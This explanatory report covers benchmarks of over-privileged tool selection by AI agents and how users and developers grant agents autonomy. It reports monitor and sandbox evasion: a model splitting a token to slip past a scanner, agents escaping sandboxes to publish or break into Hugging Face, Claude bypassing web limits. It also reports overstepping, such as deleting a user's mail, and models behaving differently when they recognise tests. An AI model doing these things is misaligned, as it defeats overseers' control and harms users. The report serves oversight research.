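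Ordinary safety training didn't fix over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request and choosing a limited tool for a legitimate one appear to be separate skills. When Yang and colleagues trained models to prefer limited tools, Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged use fell to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests.

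The scenarios are simpler than real work, because the limited tools are always sufficient. A real agent can't be sure that an error is temporary, and trying a stronger tool may be reasonable when a service has been down all day. The models were also allowed to use all six tools, so they broke no rule. The results show that if an organisation gives models a powerful tool for emergencies, many will use it after a minor fault.

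### Showing agents what each tool can do

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) ran the same 544 scenarios with a label on every tool giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. This tests one part of the elastic scheme, since the agents could read the costs but had no budget.

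They compared the labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. In the main tests, each limited tool failed on its first call and worked on its second.

| Model | Early use of a powerful tool: no help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Finished without a powerful tool: no help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
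| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

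"Early" means before the agent had tried all three limited tools, as in the original benchmark. Privilege labels reduced early use for every model that had much room to improve. A label in the same format that gave the tool's response time didn't reduce it for any model, so the information about privilege caused the reduction.

But for most models, the labels only delayed the choice of a powerful tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without the labels or the instruction, it tried one limited tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three limited tools once and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it tried the first tool again, which worked.

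The original score doesn't count delayed use of a powerful tool, so it can make an agent look more restrained than it is. Without the labels or the instruction, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool early in 18.0% of scenarios, but at some point in 87.3%. With both, it still did so in 57.0%.

Some unfinished scenarios reflect caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Llama only appeared restrained, because after an error it often called tools that didn't exist. Llama's result differs sharply from the 55.9% that Yang and colleagues reported, which suggests that these rates depend on how a model is run as well as on the model.

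Parkinson and colleagues also tested the small models with every tool working on the first call. The two small Qwen models then used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios, so most of their excess use of powerful tools was a reaction to errors. A promising safeguard is for ordinary code in the harness to retry a failed call before the model receives the error, though nobody has tested this in that setting.

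Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition once, and a language model drafted the labels. The labels separated limited from powerful tools perfectly, which a real company's labels would not. The team also replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers in tests on two models, and most of the benefit remained. But an attacker who can edit a label could mislead the agent, so the labels have to come from a trusted source. Even with correct labels, most models sometimes used a powerful tool they didn't need, so the only way to be sure that an agent won't use such a tool is to withhold it.

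### The cost of a tight grant

If an agent's permissions are too narrow, it may have to ask the user for more again and again. Approval fatigue can then lead the user to grant everything so that the work can continue, which may give the agent broader permissions than she would have chosen at the start. Administrators can make the same mistake, and AWS warns them not to widen an agent's permissions after an access error without first checking whether the access was legitimate.

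The evidence is limited but fairly encouraging on whether agents with fewer privileges can still complete their tasks. Wu and colleagues rewrote 95 skills so that the excess actions ran only when a task called for them. Excess actions across the test tasks fell from 472 to 54, and the agents still completed every legitimate task. In the test of labels, adding both the labels and the instruction lowered the share of scenarios completed by about five percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, but raised it from 66.7% to 82.0% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

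Both tests favour tight grants because they were designed so that a smaller set of permissions was enough. They don't show what happens when a grant leaves out something the task needs. A strict system can be safe but almost useless. FAVA, for example, blocked nearly all the permitted work on two sets of tests.

Better planning can avoid some extra requests. An agent that picks the local plan for the report never has to ask about the analysis service. When an agent does need more access, the system can group its requests. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulated attack, the owner would have received one question about 22 private repositories instead of 22 prompts. A single large request is also easier to recognise as strange when the task was to summarise a list of issues.

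The burden of a tight grant also depends on which permission it restricts. Asking the worker about every file in the approved folder would interrupt her many times and prevent little harm, while asking about each email interrupts her once per report and can keep a client's records from reaching a stranger.

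## Permission to work with less supervision

Narrowing a grant limits what an agent can reach, but not how long it may work before someone looks at what it has done. The worker could give her assistant more autonomy but no new permissions by letting it draft the report overnight without checking in, while still requiring her manager's approval before the email goes out.

People give an agent more autonomy by letting it run for longer, checking it less often or giving it access to more of the internet. An agent can have a lot of autonomy but few permissions, like a nightly job that sorts one folder unattended. An assistant that can run any command on a company's servers but asks for approval before each one has broad permissions and little autonomy.

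*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, also separates autonomy from capability. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without the user's involvement, and capability is how well it performs on benchmarks. Most evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks. A high score suggests that an agent can finish a long job, but not that it should work on one unsupervised.

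*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 products and rates their autonomy by the user's role, from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants are at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents are at levels 4 and 5. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had started. Choosing such a product therefore grants most of the autonomy before the user types a request.

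According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), an agent also has more autonomy than its official level if people approve its actions as a formality. A firm that cites human approval as a safeguard should therefore show how long its reviewers take, how often they edit or refuse a proposal, and whether they catch wrong proposals planted as a test. If its reviewers did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the agent would be almost unsupervised.

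### What should be in place first

Developers and researchers mostly propose four conditions for giving an agent more autonomy: relevant test results, working monitoring, a way to stop the agent, and effects that people can undo.

The tests need to match the new work in length as well as in kind, because a model that respects a limit for ten minutes may have lost track of it by the next morning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

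Monitoring has to cover the whole run, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. In one case OpenAI describes, a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in what the scanner checked.

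A stop control helps only after someone decides to use it, and most of the delay in stopping a model comes before that. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report from ITHome, reports that a research model's output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. But when a model in training reached the live internet in September, monitoring took up to 15 minutes to flag the breach, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports.

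Users of commercial agents may have cruder controls. Most products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* let users stop the agent, but some had no fine-grained way to do it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long a person takes to regain competent control when an agent hands over to them, what information they receive, and what the agent does while they catch up.

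How easily an agent's actions can be undone depends on the task. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) advises engineers to choose a level of autonomy for each task and to ask "what verification makes that level defensible?" A draft written overnight is easy to throw away, but a form submitted on somebody else's website is hard to take back. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-reading tool, so in practice it had wider network access than Anthropic had intended. Anthropic found minimal real-world harm in these cases.

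### How users loosen supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions to find out how much autonomy people grant agents. The data came from Claude Code, a product used mainly by programmers, and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build on its models. The API covers a wide range of agents, but Anthropic could examine only single tool calls there. Most of the findings about supervision therefore come from Claude Code, whose records show whole sessions.

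New users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By roughly 750 sessions the share had passed 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the point where it stops.)

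The two trends are consistent, because someone who approves every action can refuse the next one and so has little reason to interrupt. Once she stops reviewing each one, interrupting is the main way left to correct the agent before it finishes. Experienced users therefore seem to be replacing approval with interruption, though the figures can't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

The figures don't prove growing trust either. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that some users may only have been adjusting the product to their preferences. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The default has since changed to automated review, so many newcomers now start with a level of autonomy that earlier users had to choose.

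Among the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked alone before stopping also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It supports this with an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

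This comparison is weaker than it looks, because METR's five-hour figure measures how long a person would need, while the 45 minutes are how long the agent ran. The model also succeeded at five-hour tasks only half the time, which may be enough to make it worth using but is hardly a reason to check it less.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent dataset of real sessions with coding agents, shows similarly long runs and a slightly lower rate of interruption. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted 55 minutes or more. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. They more often let the agent finish and then told it what to correct. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

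*SWE-chat* also reports that code changes for which people relied fully on the agent introduced security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of collaborative ones. The lack of supervision may not account for the whole difference, since the projects people delegate fully may differ from the others. But a user who checks only whether the program works would miss most of these flaws, and could become more confident in the agent as the flaws accumulate.

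### When OpenAI set its conditions

Developers also grant autonomy to models that their own staff are training or trying out. In 2026, OpenAI set some conditions before a permission was in use and others only after something had gone wrong.

The long-horizon model described in OpenAI's July post could work alone for very long periods, and some employees used it under monitoring. In one internal evaluation, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task taken from a public competition. It was instructed to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the competition's rules, which required entrants to submit through GitHub. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and built on it.

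After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck.

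Limited access and monitoring were in place from the start, which allowed OpenAI to notice the problem and pause. The conditions that addressed these particular failures came later. OpenAI defends this order by arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That is a good argument for granting limited permission at first, but it is weaker when the agent can reach the public internet, because what it publishes there may be impossible to take back.

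In the same month, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then found signs that Astra, its next model, might have what it calls critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any such model, so this condition was set in advance. But many research environments fell short of the stricter standards OpenAI adopted in August, and the company kept the affected work paused until it could upgrade them.

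Under one of the August rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The agent's permission to continue then depends on someone being able to clear the alert. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

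Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) still gives the model as an example of one the company is holding back. This is the clearest case of a test result keeping a permission from taking effect, though outsiders could judge the decision better if OpenAI published the score a model needs to pass.

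The September breach, in which a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to reach the internet, led to another pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

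In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, Bu describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing every affected run, so approval can lapse while a run is under way.

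The proposal responded to past incidents but came before the training runs it would govern. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access.

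### Who checks the developer

In each of these cases, OpenAI both set the condition and decided whether it had met it. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The same article reports that California is suing the company, alleging that about 80 incidents showed a "loss of control".

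One evaluator, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

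Competition gives developers a reason to delay setting conditions, since a company that waits for better safeguards may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI has proposed shared rules that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each level of capability before moving to the next. As summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

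### The argument from a good record

Both users and developers tend to widen autonomy after things have gone well for a while. Written out, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. The record shows how the agent itself behaves, mistakes included.
2. The new work resembles the work in the record.
3. The record is long enough to reveal the failures that matter.
4. The agent behaves the same way when it recognises a test as when it doesn't.

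If all four hold, a clean record is good evidence that the agent can work with less supervision.

An agent's record under supervision partly reflects the supervisor's work. If a user interrupts an agent in 9% of its turns and the project turns out well, her corrections may be the reason, and the agent may do worse without them.

Counting approvals can also be a poor way to measure trust, because a run of them may reflect tiredness as much as trust. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that asks less often when its user has approved most of its earlier requests. In a test with simulated users, one who approved 95% of changes no longer had to review the plan for low-risk work. Signs of serious risk, such as a change to security-sensitive files, still brought back the review, which is an important safeguard if a user has been approving requests out of tiredness.

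New work often stops resembling old work when an agent's autonomy changes. Earlier OpenAI models tended to give up when they hit the limits of a sandbox. Their clean record resulted from giving up, so it was little evidence of how a model that would spend an hour looking for a way out would behave. Summer Yue's agent had managed a small test inbox for weeks before it deleted mail from her real one. A longer run or a larger mailbox can count as a new kind of task even if the instructions stay the same.

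Rare failures are a problem of arithmetic. Suppose an agent fails at each task with the same independent probability *p*. The chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 50 good reports, the worker's assistant could still have a failure rate as high as about 6%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 tasks without a failure. That much testing may be unnecessary for minor errors such as a misplaced comma, and she can learn a lot about small, frequent errors from a few dozen reports. But those reports are almost no help in judging whether the assistant will one day send a client's records to a stranger.

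Large developers do have records of that size. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In August 2026 an automated monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions, out of more than a billion. If blocks occurred independently, someone who watched 1,000 decisions would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. Some blocks were presumably false alarms, but separate reviews of the agents' transcripts still sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. A company that runs agents on this scale can see failures every week that a single user will probably never find in her own record.

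The last premise fails if a model behaves well because it has recognised a test. Clean test runs, however many, would then show only how it behaves in tests. OpenAI's training guidelines call for developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds at which further progress is blocked. They also recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the software that grades the model, so that training doesn't teach it to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning.

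Another approach is to make tests look more like ordinary use. AI Brief (2026) describes how OpenAI used about 1.3 million anonymised conversations to simulate a model's deployment before release. For coding agents, the method simulates the results of tool calls, so tests run without affecting live systems. OpenAI reports that models were less likely to recognise these simulations as tests, and that the predicted rates of unwanted behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. This is accurate enough to plan for common problems, but the method cannot predict behaviours too rare to appear in the simulation.

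Developers can also look for evidence that the model doesn't choose to show. OpenAI's monitors inspect activity inside the model as it produces each piece of text, and one of Apollo's four questions concerns internal use, where a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. Cutting training off from the internet works the same whether or not the model thinks it is being tested, but in September a single misconfiguration restored the connection.
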